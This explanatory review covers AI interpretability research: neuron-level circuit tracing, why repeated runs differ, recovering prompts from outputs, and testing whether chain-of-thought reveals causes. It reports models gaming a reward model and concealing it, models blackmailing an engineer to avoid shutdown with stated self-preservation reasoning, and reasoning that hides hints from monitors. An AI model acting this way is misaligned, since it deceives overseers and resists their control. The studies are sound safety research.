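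Error nodes exist because transcoders copy MLPs imperfectly. Arora and colleagues avoid them by tracing the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Circuits made of the neurons' own activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the outputs of the MLP's second matrix, which mixes the neurons together. Earlier comparisons had mostly used those outputs, which may explain the usual objection that a neuron-level circuit would be too large.

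Arora and colleagues freeze more of the model than Anthropic does when they assign credit. Llama's neurons use a function called SiLU, which multiplies a number x by a factor σ(x) between 0 and 1. If x is 2, the factor is about 0.88 and the result is 1.76. Arora and colleagues treat this factor as a constant, along with the attention weights and the divisors in normalisation. Where the model multiplies two signals together, they split the credit equally between them. This method assigns credit to every neuron in one backward pass, while their version of integrated gradients needs ten. It also usually finds smaller circuits. But the frozen factors are additional quantities whose values the trace does not explain.

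They tested this on sentences in which a verb must agree with its subject, as in "the parents are" and "the parent is". About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons were enough to produce almost all of its preference for the right form. When the researchers set every other neuron to its average activation, the preference remained. When they did this to the 200 instead, it nearly disappeared. Agreement is a simple task, though, and the sentences followed fixed templates.

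Using the same method on the Dallas question, the researchers found 257 important neurons. They picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups similar to those in Claude: Dallas, Texas, state, capital, naming a capital, and naming Austin. Changing the activations in any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. Across 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron in the group for naming a capital switched most answers from the capital to the state.

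The traces of the two models were reassuringly similar, even though they used different units. But the researchers knew the earlier result when they chose the 23 neurons, so the agreement between the groups is weaker evidence than the interventions. The trace also includes the other 234 neurons, and Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit is still too large for a person to read easily.

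### Labelling the graphs automatically

In *ADAG*, the same team (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tried to automate interpreting these graphs. For each neuron in a graph, their program calculates how much each word of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron raised or lowered the score of each likely next token. It groups neurons that have similar values on both measures. A language model proposes descriptions of each group, and another model tries to predict the group's numbers from each description alone. The description that gives the best predictions becomes the group's label.

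On questions about state capitals, automatic labels predicted which words had activated a group about as well as human labels did, with average correlations of 0.77 and 0.78 respectively. The automatic labels were better at predicting a group's effect on the output, at 0.81 against 0.65. The comparison covered only eight groups from a task that researchers already understood well, and a person still chose the number of groups.

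The study is also a reason to distrust labels based on nearby text. Beyond the first three layers, the eight tokens before a neuron's activation were increasingly not enough to explain it. Neurons in early layers often had their largest effect on later tokens. A neuron that seems to respond to the word "is" may be responding to a question several sentences earlier.

### Traces of unwanted behaviour

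Tracing would be most useful for answers that worry developers. Lindsey and colleagues tried it on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in a reward model, a program that scores answers during training. This version of Haiku had also learned not to reveal that it did so. One supposed flaw was that the reward model gave higher scores to poems followed by a verse about the poem itself, and Haiku often added such a verse.

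The graph for the first word of such a verse contained features for the reward model's flaws. One of them was active in all 100 short conversations the researchers tried, but in only one of 100 cases when they presented the same text outside a conversation. Inhibiting these features together cut the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%. When the model recommended chocolate as a soup ingredient, most of the support came from ordinary recipe features. Training had apparently built in that habit separately, so the hidden goal explained only a small part of the recommendation.

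In preliminary notes published in May 2026, Anthropic used features from Claude Haiku 4.5 and addressed the risk of picking the wrong feature. When asked for the colour of grass, a Claude model activated two features that responded to the word "green" and made the model more likely to say it. Inhibiting the first changed the answer to "Red", while inhibiting the second had no effect. The second feature was connected to later features related to the numerical codes that web pages use for colours. When the researchers asked for the code for green, inhibiting the second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

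A language model tried to pick, from each of ten groups of look-alike features, the one that would change the answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.46 when it saw only texts that activated each feature. Its score improved to 0.36 when it also saw the tokens and later features that each feature promoted, so these connections help but are far from enough to identify the right feature.

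The team applied the same approach to a blackmail scenario like the one in which an earlier Claude model had threatened an engineer. Haiku 4.5 normally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses. Of several features related to desperation, only one had connections that suggested it was involved in acting on desperation rather than discussing it. It was also the only one that made the model resort to blackmail when the researchers increased its activation. This shows that the feature can cause blackmail, but not what leads a model to make a threat without such interference. To find that out, researchers would need a trace of the run that produced the threat, with few enough error nodes to follow it back to the emails the model read.

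## Running the same query repeatedly

If nobody saved the activations when a model made a threat, researchers have to run the prompt again, and the model may then write something else. Repeated runs differ because the software usually picks each token at random from the likely ones, because rounding errors change with the load on the server, and because operators change the model, the software or the hardware. The forward pass itself involves no chance, so the same input with the same arithmetic gives identical activations. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a blog post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, demonstrates this for a single operation. A short program multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the type of chip that runs most language models, and gets exactly the same result every time.

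### Random choices between tokens

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give the example of a customer service agent that has to choose its next step. Suppose the model gives a logit of 2.5 to looking up the order, 1.35 to passing the case to a human, 1 to asking a question and −1 to refusing. The software turns logits z into probabilities with

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much the choice varies. At T = 1, the four options have probabilities of 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%. Lowering T to 0.5 raises the first to 87%, and raising T to 2 lowers it to 45%. The formula doesn't work for T = 0, so at that setting the software normally just takes the token with the highest logit.

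At other temperatures, the software draws a number between 0 and 1. In this example, the model looks up the order if the number is below 0.637 and passes the case on if it is between 0.637 and 0.839. The numbers come from a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. With the same seed and probabilities, a model writes the same text even at a high temperature.

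The next token is drawn at random after the forward pass. If one run looks up the order and another passes the case on, their activations can be identical up to that choice. An attribution graph could help explain why passing the case on had a 20% chance, but that option was selected because the random number drawn happened to be, say, 0.7. From the next token on, the runs have different inputs and can use different pathways, like any two prompts.

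### Why rounding depends on other users

Setting the temperature to zero removes the draw, but answers from most servers still vary. The reason is that computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition matters:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, the 0.1 disappears when the computer adds it to a much larger number. A forward pass consists largely of long sums, and each can lose digits this way.

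The order in which a GPU adds numbers can depend on the size of the batch, which is the group of requests that a server processes together to save time. When more users send requests, the batch grows, and the software may switch to an order that is faster for the new size. Many people instead assume that the order varies because the GPU's processors finish their work at unpredictable times. Thinking Machines Lab rejects this explanation for language models, because their forward pass normally adds numbers in a fixed order for a given batch.

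*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers. If there is only one sum, the GPU splits it between two processors, which gives (a + b) + (c + d). If there are four, each processor can take whole sums and add them from left to right, which gives ((a + b) + c) + d. Suppose the GPU keeps three significant digits and the numbers are 1,000, 4, 4 and 4. The split sum comes to 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. The left-to-right sum stays at 1,000, because each 4 is too small to change it.

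In a language model, such differences shift the logits slightly. This usually has no effect on the text, but if the top two tokens are nearly tied, the shift can reverse their order and change which one is chosen. That token then becomes part of the input, so the rest of the answer may differ too. Other users' requests affect the answer only by changing how the server does its calculations, and no information from them passes into it.

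### One thousand answers about Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model wrote 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and the other eight as "New York City". A few near-ties between tokens can produce this much variety, since seven independent choices between two tokens would allow 128 texts.

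After the company replaced the routines whose order of addition depended on the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the new routines, or 42 seconds after some improvements to those routines.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how close the top two logits have to be for batching to change the top token. They had a model with 0.5 billion parameters predict the next token at 32,640 points in existing texts, first with each text alone and then in batches of 32. The top token changed 62 times, or in 0.19% of cases. In each case, the top two logits had been less than 0.05 apart, which was true of only 4.3% of all predictions. When they ran the texts alone a second time, nothing changed.

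Batching changed the top token less often when the numbers had more digits. In a separate run on another chip, it changed the top token 45 times with one common 16-bit number format and 320 times with another that keeps fewer digits. It never did with 32-bit numbers, but these take about twice the memory and computation.

Rare changes add up over a long answer. After the researchers trained a version of the model on school mathematics, 53.8% of its answers differed somewhere depending on whether the query ran alone or in a batch, although the answers averaged only about 120 tokens. Training the model to separate its top two logits more widely reduced this to 38.1%, but lowered accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. The wording can change without changing the result. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing only the load on a server changed the model's final answer on 33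 of 1,319 mathematics problems.

The shifts are also less random than they seem. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty got identical statistics from batches of 16, 32 and 64, presumably because the software added numbers in the same order for all three. Batching had no effect on 512-token texts at any batch size they tried, but with 384-token texts, a batch of eight changed the gap between the top two logits in more than half of the predictions. A developer who tested only the longer texts would wrongly conclude that the model always gives repeatable results.

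Rounding can also change the output above temperature zero. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, found that token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably between batched runs, while those near 0 or 1 barely changed. In the customer service example, suppose rounding moves the boundary between the first two options from 0.637 to 0.639. A random draw of 0.638 would then lead to a different action, even with the same seed.

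### Whether the same experts run

Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which a layer contains many alternative MLPs (the experts) and runs only a few of them for each token. A small component called the router scores all the experts and selects the k with the highest scores. The layer's output is

y = Σ gᵢEᵢ(x)

where the sum covers only the selected experts, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and the weights gᵢ come from a softmax over the selected experts' scores. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model that researchers often use to study this, selects 8 of 128 experts in each such layer.

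The popular claim that no fixed set of neurons handles a query fits mixture-of-experts models particularly well, because they run whole blocks of neurons, called experts, for one token and not for another. The model still calculates its selection from the input; Hydari and Iqbal call this "a routing decision, not a coin flip". But rounding can change the selection, because near-ties are common. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) found that in two such models, the last expert chosen led the first one left out by less than 0.1 in 62% to 79% of selections.

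Crossing that line can also have a larger effect than switching an ordinary neuron on or off. A ReLU neuron outputs almost nothing on either side of its threshold, so a tiny change in input there has a tiny effect. But when two experts swap places, the layer replaces one expert's entire contribution with the other's.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, measured how often a model's routers select different experts when two programs process the same text. They had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 mathematics problems in SGLang, which serves models, and then ran the same text through Megatron, which trains them. About 10% of the routers selected different experts, and 94% of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer. In a similar comparison with a 24-layer model, *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch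 in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found the same experts in every layer for only 8% of tokens. For tokens with different experts in seven or more layers, the differences between the two programs' logits were spread almost twice as widely as for tokens with the same experts throughout.

Both comparisons are between programs that differ in more than batch size. There is less direct evidence about batching. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran prompts in different batches and got one distinct text from Qwen3-8B, which has no experts, and two from Qwen3-30B-A3B. An earlier round gave two from Qwen3-8B and four from Qwen3-30B-A3B. The test did not log which experts were selected, so it can't show that they caused the difference. But batching causes the same kind of rounding differences, and with so many near-ties it would be surprising if it never changed which experts are selected.

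Some designs deliberately let other requests influence expert selection. Together, the tokens in a batch of 64 can use 95% of a layer's experts, and loading that many from memory is slow. *XShare* (2026) therefore proposes selecting experts for the batch as a whole. The neurons that process one user's prompt would then depend on what other users had asked.

Running different experts doesn't always change the result much. *Routing Drift Alone Does Not Diagnose Failure in Merged MoE LLMs* (2026) studied models in which merging had changed which experts ran. The old and new selections produced layer outputs that pointed in similar directions, with average cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.98, even though the individual experts that were swapped were almost unrelated. The selections may therefore do similar work as groups, although their output vectors could still differ in length and in their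 effects on later layers.

*Router Drift Control* (2026) shows that two sets of experts can produce exactly the same token probabilities, so nobody can tell from the output which set the model used. But an operator can record the selection using a setting described in *Miles v0.1* (2026), which makes SGLang return the selected experts' ID numbers along with the text. For 1,000 tokens in a model with 48 layers and eight selected experts per layer, that is about 384,000 numbers, or 1.5 megabytes.

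Ma and colleagues used such records to make the training program run the same experts as the serving program. This halved the average difference between the two programs' token probabilities and brought it close to the level of a similar model without experts. Most of the extra difference had therefore come from the two programs running different experts.

### What repeatable answers cost

Software is batch-invariant if its result for a request does not depend on the other requests in the batch. vLLM, another widely used serving program, has a batch-invariant mode. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, a request with a fixed seed gives the same output in this mode regardless of batch size or order, even at a temperature of 0.7.

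The mode that makes answers repeatable is slow because it can't adapt its order of addition to the batch. Zhao and colleagues found that it cut the number of tokens a server produced per second by up to 74%. The slowdown affects every request in a batch, even those that don't need a repeatable answer. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that when one of 11 requests needed a repeatable answer, throughput for the whole group fell by 56%.

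Several newer systems avoid much of this cost:

- CoRun, the system that Zhao and colleagues built, processes each prompt alone and then fills up the batch with dummy tokens so that its size never changes. It produced 15% to 324% more tokens per second than vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but it wastes most of its work when few users are active.
- Gond, Kamath and colleagues, in *LLM-42*, generate tokens with the ordinary fast software, recheck them with a fixed order of addition, and go back if a token fails the check. Only requests that need repeatable answers incur the extra work.
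- Detent keeps the fast routines that are batch-invariant by themselves and stops the batch from influencing which of them the server uses. Xin and colleagues measured 1.04 to 1.17 times the standard time per token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the repeatable modes of vLLM and SGLang. Detent also works for mixtures of experts.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on a large Chinese model, describes custom batch-invariant routines for both training and serving, with minimal overhead. Overhead is therefore a weaker reason to accept unrepeatable answers than it was in 2025.

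Whether a repeatable mode delivers what it promises is another matter. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, compared pairs of runs that should have given the same logits to the last bit. The table shows how many pairs matched for two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B:

| Difference between the two runs | vLLM, standard mode, Llama | vLLM, batch-invariant mode, Llama | vLLM, batch-invariant mode, Gemma | SGLang, deterministic mode, Gemma |
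|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other requests in the batch | 177 of 296 | 296 of 296 | 193 of 296 | 206 of 296 |
| Prompt processed whole or in pieces | 49 of 90 | 90 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 70 of 90 |
| Answer generated token by token or read in at once | 53 of 384 | 384 of 384 | 5 of 384 | 5 of 384 |
| Start of the prompt reused from memory or recomputed | 3 of 14 | 14 of 14 | 11 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

A mismatch in one bit of one logit counts as a failure here, so most of these differences would not change the text. But they show that a mode can work perfectly for one model and fail for another. The team's own system, Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and computer-checked proofs support its guarantee. So far it runs only on a single GPU and doesn't support mixture-of-experts models.

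### What a replay needs

To reproduce an answer exactly, an operator needs the complete input, including any hidden instructions, retrieved documents and tool results. The operator also needs the same model, seed, software and hardware, and either the original batch conditions or software that prevents batch conditions from affecting the output. Even Zhao and colleagues promise identical answers only while the hardware, software version, number format and division of work between chips stay the same. *IsoMoE* (2026) notes that the number and type of GPUs can change the output even at temperature zero.

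Exact integer arithmetic could make a model's outputs depend less on hardware, because the order of addition doesn't affect a sum of whole numbers. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) reports that a model using it selected the same experts on every type of machine tested.

Retraining a deleted model may not reproduce it. *MoE Pretraining* (2026) found that dividing the same training run differently between chips changed the resulting mixture-of-experts model about 80% as much as a new random seed would have. The new model was just as good, but tracing its outputs would not explain the original model's outputs.

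Researchers who have the full text of an answer don't need the seed, because the text shows which tokens the model sampled. They can feed the prompt and the answer back into the model and record the activations at every token. However, the model then reads the whole answer at once, whereas the original run generated it token by token. In the test by Qin and colleagues, the two methods gave identical logits for Llama in only 53 of 384 cases under standard vLLM. These differences hardly matter for most tokens in a model without experts, because rounding errors are tiny compared with the errors of a transcoder. In a mixture of experts, the second run may use different blocks of neurons, so researchers would need a log of which blocks the original run used to be sure of tracing the right ones.

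Near-ties also limit what a perfect record can explain. In the runs about Feynman, the activations just before the 103rd token were probably almost the same in all 1,000 cases. An attribution graph for "Queens" would then look much like one for "New York City", with nearly equal support for both. The graph could show why both were likely, but not why eight runs differed, because that would depend on the last digits of the sums.

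When a model without experts runs a query again, it repeats the same operations with slightly different rounding until a token changes. The popular claim that each run takes a new pathway at random is therefore wrong for these models. It is more accurate for a mixture of experts on an ordinary server, because two runs of the same prompt may use different experts before their texts differ. Each run still uses a definite set of experts, which the operator can log.

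## Inferring causes from the output text alone

People who use a model through a company's service usually see only the text it wrote, with no record of its activations or of which experts it used. That text often fits several prompts, and even someone who knows the prompt can't tell from the text which of its words mattered. Researchers who can also rerun the model learn more by replacing one sentence of a long answer and seeing how the rest changes. The model's written reasoning is useful evidence too, but it often leaves out something that changed the answer.

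### How many prompts fit one answer

GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so there are around 3 × 10²³ possible five-token prompts but only 50,000 possible next tokens. On average, each token is the top choice for about 6 × 10¹⁸ prompts. Most of those prompts are gibberish, but "Paris" completes many sensible ones, just as the two-neuron network gave the same output for different inputs.

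A longer answer narrows the range of likely prompts. For example, three paragraphs about the height of the Eiffel Tower are unlikely to be a reply to a question about capitals. But different wordings of a request can produce the same text, and the software picks tokens at random, so repeating a prompt can produce a different text.

Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, therefore look for any prompt that would produce a similar answer, not necessarily the original prompt. They had a model write a short text starting from each token in its vocabulary, reversed the order of the tokens, and trained a second model on the result, so that it learned to predict the previous token instead of the next one. After further training on prompts and answers, the second model can be given an answer in reverse and generate a possible prompt for it, also in reverse. Running it several times gives several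 candidates. This could help a developer find requests that lead to a harmful answer, but it doesn't show which of them a user typed.

A model's full list of next-token probabilities contains much more information than the token it picks. Two prompts may both make "Paris" the top choice but give different small probabilities to "Lyon" or "located". *Language Model Inversion* (2023) showed that a program trained on such lists could often recover a hidden prompt from a single list.

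Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, found a way to use the lists for many successive tokens. If h is the final list of numbers from which the model computes its logits, and wᵢ is the row of the last matrix that belongs to token i, then

log pᵢ − log pⱼ = (wᵢ − wⱼ) · h

For a model where h has 4,096 numbers, about 4,096 of these differences are normally enough to work out h, however large the vocabulary is. The shorter lists made it practical to train a model on up to 32 tokens' worth of probabilities and test it on 64. The table shows how often different methods recovered a prompt to Llama 2 Chat word for word:

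| Information available | General instructions | Coding requests | Requests to an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the answers only | 21.1% | 16.9% | 1.2% |
| Probabilities for one token | 24.3% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| Probabilities for 64 tokens | 51.1% | 60.5% | 13.0% |

The methods were trained on general instructions, so the other two columns show how well they worked on unfamiliar prompts. More tokens help because parts of a prompt may not affect the output until later in the answer. According to Suhail and colleagues, the text-only method uses about 64 answers to the same prompt, an advantage an ordinary reader lacks. Recovery was harder with a newer model, Llama 3 Instruct. Given probabilities for 32 tokens, a method trained on 16 tokens recovered 32.6% of general instructions, compared with 45.4% for Llama 2 Chat.

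### Recovering the exact prompt from hidden states

An operator who has saved the activations can do better still. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that two different prompts almost never give the same final state at the last token. In symbols, if r(s) is that state for prompt s, then

s ≠ s′ ⟹ r(s) ≠ r(s′)

with probability one. A function with this property is called injective. The proof assumes that the model's initial parameters come from a continuous random distribution, that training takes a finite number of gradient steps, and that every function in the network is real-analytic. Real-analytic functions are smooth in a strong sense. GELU, a common activation function, qualifies, but ReLU doesn't because of its sharp corner.

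The argument has four steps:

1. For two fixed prompts, take the squared distance between their final states as a function of the model's parameters. This function is real-analytic too.
2. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve drawn on a page has no area.
3. It isn't zero everywhere, because some choice of parameters separates the prompts. For instance, an attention head could attend almost entirely to the first token that differs.
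4. Random initial parameters therefore have no chance of landing where the two states coincide. A training step can stretch or bend the distribution of parameters, but it can't squeeze it into a set without volume.

Someone would have to build an exception on purpose, for example by giving two tokens identical embeddings. The theorem also doesn't establish how far apart the states are, which matters because a computer's rounding could make two close states identical. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore compared the final states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no matches in any of six models. In the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.62 apart, far above the matching threshold of one millionth. They then added every possible next token to each of the ten prompts with the most similar states and found no matches among the more than 343 billion resulting pairs.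 *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) found no matches in Llama 3 or Qwen models either, even after rounding activations to 8 bits.

Nikolaou and colleagues recover a prompt one token at a time, which is possible because the state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point. Their program tries different first tokens until one reproduces the recorded first state, then does the same for the second token, and so on. It recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens exactly from GPT-2 small, in 28 seconds on average. Trying tokens in random order took more than an hour.

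The program needs the states at every position in one layer. The theorem implies that the last state alone identifies the prompt, but the researchers leave the problem of recovering the prompt efficiently from that state to future work. Uniqueness also holds only for inputs made of real tokens. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that a search allowed to use arbitrary numbers in place of embeddings can find an input that gives nearly the same output but doesn't resemble the original.

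These results matter for privacy, since anyone who obtains the saved states can recover the user's prompt, but they do little to explain why the model gave a particular answer. "The capital of France is" and "the capital of France is" have different final states, although capitalizing the first word hardly affects the answer. Every word leaves a trace whether or not the model used it, so finding a word's trace is no evidence that the answer depended on that word. Testing this still requires changing the words in the recovered prompt and running the model again.

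### Rewriting one sentence of an answer

A long answer gives researchers more evidence about causes than a short one, because each token the model writes becomes part of its next input. This matters most for reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. If a model writes "Let me convert this to decimal", that sentence is one of the causes of the text that follows, and researchers can replace it to test its effect.

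However, a single answer is only one draw from the many that the model could have written. It doesn't show whether a given sentence was necessary or whether the model would have reached the same result without it. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, estimate this by resampling:

1. They keep the text up to and including the sentence, have the model continue from there 100 times, and record the final answers.
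2. They do the same with the text that comes before the sentence, so that the model writes a new sentence in its place.
3. From the second set, they keep only the runs in which the new sentence has a different meaning.

If p(a) is the share of runs that end in answer a with the original sentence, and p′(a) is the share with a different sentence, the original sentence's importance is

Σ p′(a) log(p′(a) / p(a))

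summed over all answers. This is zero if the sentence makes no difference. If there is one right and one wrong answer, and the sentence raises the chance of the right one from 40% to 80%, the importance is about 0.38.

Bogdan and colleagues applied the method to a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. They chose ten hard math problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and used one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences, so at 100 continuations per sentence, a typical solution requires about 14,400 continuations.

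In one problem, a model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first counted four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits, which gave 20. This is one too many, because the first 6 is written as 110 in binary, without a leading zero. The chance of a correct final answer fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model switched to converting the number to decimal. The conversion gave 419,430, which has 19 binary digits, and the model later worked out why its first answer was wrong.

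An older test stops the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately. It would have missed the importance of sentence 13, because at that point the model had decided on the conversion but not yet done it. Across all 20 solutions, the older test gave the most importance to calculations. Resampling gave more importance to sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt, probably because the calculations mostly follow once the model has a plan.

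As a check, Bogdan and colleagues blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and measured how much the later sentences changed. The results correlated with those from resampling in 19 of the 20 solutions, but the average correlation was only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences close together. Both methods show that some sentences matter much more than others, but they often give different results for which sentence influenced which.

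### Reasons that come back after removal

A model may restate an idea a few sentences after researchers remove it, much as later attention heads can make up for a missing one. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore keep resampling until the idea no longer appears anywhere in the text. They define resilience as the number of attempts this takes, and measure the idea's importance using only the runs without it.

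They used this to study why models choose blackmail in a variant of the test in which Claude threatened an engineer. In the variant, an executive plans to shut down the AI system. For each of four reasoning models, they took 20 runs that ended in blackmail. Some of the reasoning contained sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which had little effect on the choice even though they look like explanations. These sentences disappeared after one to four attempts to remove them, and their importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003, equivalent to a shift of two to four percentage points in a choice between two equally likely outcomes. Sentences that planned the threat mattered more.

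So the stated wish to survive was probably not what led to blackmail in these runs. The result is weaker evidence about whether self-preservation played any part, because the emails about the shutdown are still in the prompt after the sentence is removed, and they could influence the model even if it writes nothing about survival. Macar and colleagues also stress that their method can't detect motives that exist only in the activations.

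The effect of replacing a sentence in a model's reasoning also depends on where the new sentence comes from. In tests of whether a model would choose blackmail, sentences written by hand, or copied from another model or another run, had little effect on how often it did. Sentences that the model itself produced at that point in its reasoning, such as expressions of doubt, had a much larger effect, and in some cases blackmail stopped entirely. Studies that insert handwritten sentences may therefore underestimate how much the written reasoning affects the model's behavior.

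Resampling can also detect influences that are not mentioned in the text. In another experiment, Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job candidates with identical résumés but different names. Reasoning on this task almost never mentions ethnicity or gender. Sentences that made an interview more likely were still somewhat more common for Black women than for white men, with a correlation of 0.25. On average, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for 77.5% of the gap in decisions between the two groups, though the effect was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés.

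### Planting a hint

Asking a model why it gave an answer takes much less compute than resampling, and many researchers treat the written reasoning as an explanation. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that about a quarter of recent papers that use chains of thought also treat them as a way to interpret models. But Claude's description of how it added 36 and 59 didn't match the computation researchers traced, so such explanations need to be tested.

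To test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what caused its answer, researchers usually plant a known cause. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the answer changes to that option, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, cites a 2025 study in which the reasoning did so in only 25% of such cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

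Young repeated the test with 12 open models and 498 questions. Text hints changed the answer 10,276 times, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning acknowledged them:

| Hint | Answers changed | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 2,034 | 53.9% |
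| Hidden labels on the question name this option | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with little connection to their size. The models answered only once with each hint and once without, so a few answers may have changed for reasons other than the hint.

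The figures also depend heavily on how the answers are judged. A second method, which counted any matching keyword and sent only unclear cases to three other models, gave 82.6% overall instead of 69.7%. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 98.9% and 68.3%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its 2025 result. This isn't evidence that models' explanations have become more complete, because Young's hints were more explicit and the judging differed.

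A user who sees only the final answer would miss most acknowledgements of the hint. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought referred to the hint, compared with only 28.6% of the final answers. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its final answers.

### Whether an omission makes the reasoning false

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than false, because a model computes many things in parallel and no short text could list them all. In their tests on three small models, many chains of thought that failed the hint test passed other tests, including one that replaces the whole chain with three dots and checks whether the answer changes.

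They also generated many answers to each question and calculated the chance that at least one of k answers would mention the hint. If c of n answers mention it, that chance is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. With a hint from a professor, Gemma 3 4B reached nearly 90% at k = 16. For hints in labels or visual marks, the figure hardly rose with k. Zaman and Srivastava take a rising figure as a sign of incompleteness and a flat one as a sign of real unfaithfulness.

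However, the figure rises with the number of answers sampled for any model that sometimes mentions the hint. If each answer had a 13% chance of mentioning it, there would be an 89% chance that at least one of 16 answers did. This shows that the model can produce an account that includes the hint, but it doesn't help a reader who has one of the 87% of answers that leave it out.

Macar and colleagues showed that written reasoning can affect a model's answer, and isn't just added afterwards, even when it leaves out a hint the model was given. They chose 40 chains of thought that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, then gave the same model increasingly long portions of each, this time without the hint. The more of the text the model received, the more often it gave the hinted answer, and the rise was usually gradual. They call this "nudged reasoning", because the hint seems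 to influence many small decisions. For example, "Wait", which often introduces a correction, appeared 30% less often with a hint. Any text that argues for the hinted answer would produce some of the gradual rise, so the rise doesn't show that the hint caused each step.

### Tasks that need written reasoning

The hints in these tests are so simple that a model can use them without writing anything down. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested harder hints in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It gave two Claude models and a Qwen model mathematics problems that they had failed in all ten earlier attempts, with hints such as a sum or a riddle that led to the answer. A correct answer therefore almost certainly came from the hint.

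Among 21,272 answers where the clue was too complex to use without written reasoning, METR found only three where the model may have neither mentioned the clue nor shown how it worked it out. This standard is looser than the one in the hint tests. For example, if the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", a model passes if it writes that it multiplied 8 by 2 in a dream and then added 7, because it shows the steps even though the stated source is false. When METR applied a stricter standard that required mentioning the clue, models often failed to mention even complex clues.

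The reasoning steps may be enough for monitoring. Another model, which saw the problem and the reasoning but not the clue, correctly classified 99.3% of the answers that relied on a clue and 96.2% of those that didn't. However, METR had to use an unusual prompt to make the models rely on the clues, which may also have made the models write more about the clues.

The reassurance covers only tasks that models need written reasoning to complete, and there are fewer of these each year. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and Woodruff) measured the length of tasks that models can complete without writing anything down, based on how long the tasks would take a person. This length has doubled roughly every year. GPT-5.5 could answer half of the questions that take people about three minutes.

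A blog post, *cot monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, adds that when a model rarely follows a complex clue without mentioning it, the test can't show whether the model is unable to or just less inclined to. Only inability would be a lasting safeguard, and even that would hold only until models improve.

Detecting a behaviour also differs from explaining it. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma et al., 2026) tested models with hints from supposed authorities. A monitor that read the reasoning identified which answers had changed, but so did a rule that used only the final answer. Seven analyses of model internals found no compact mechanism behind the change.

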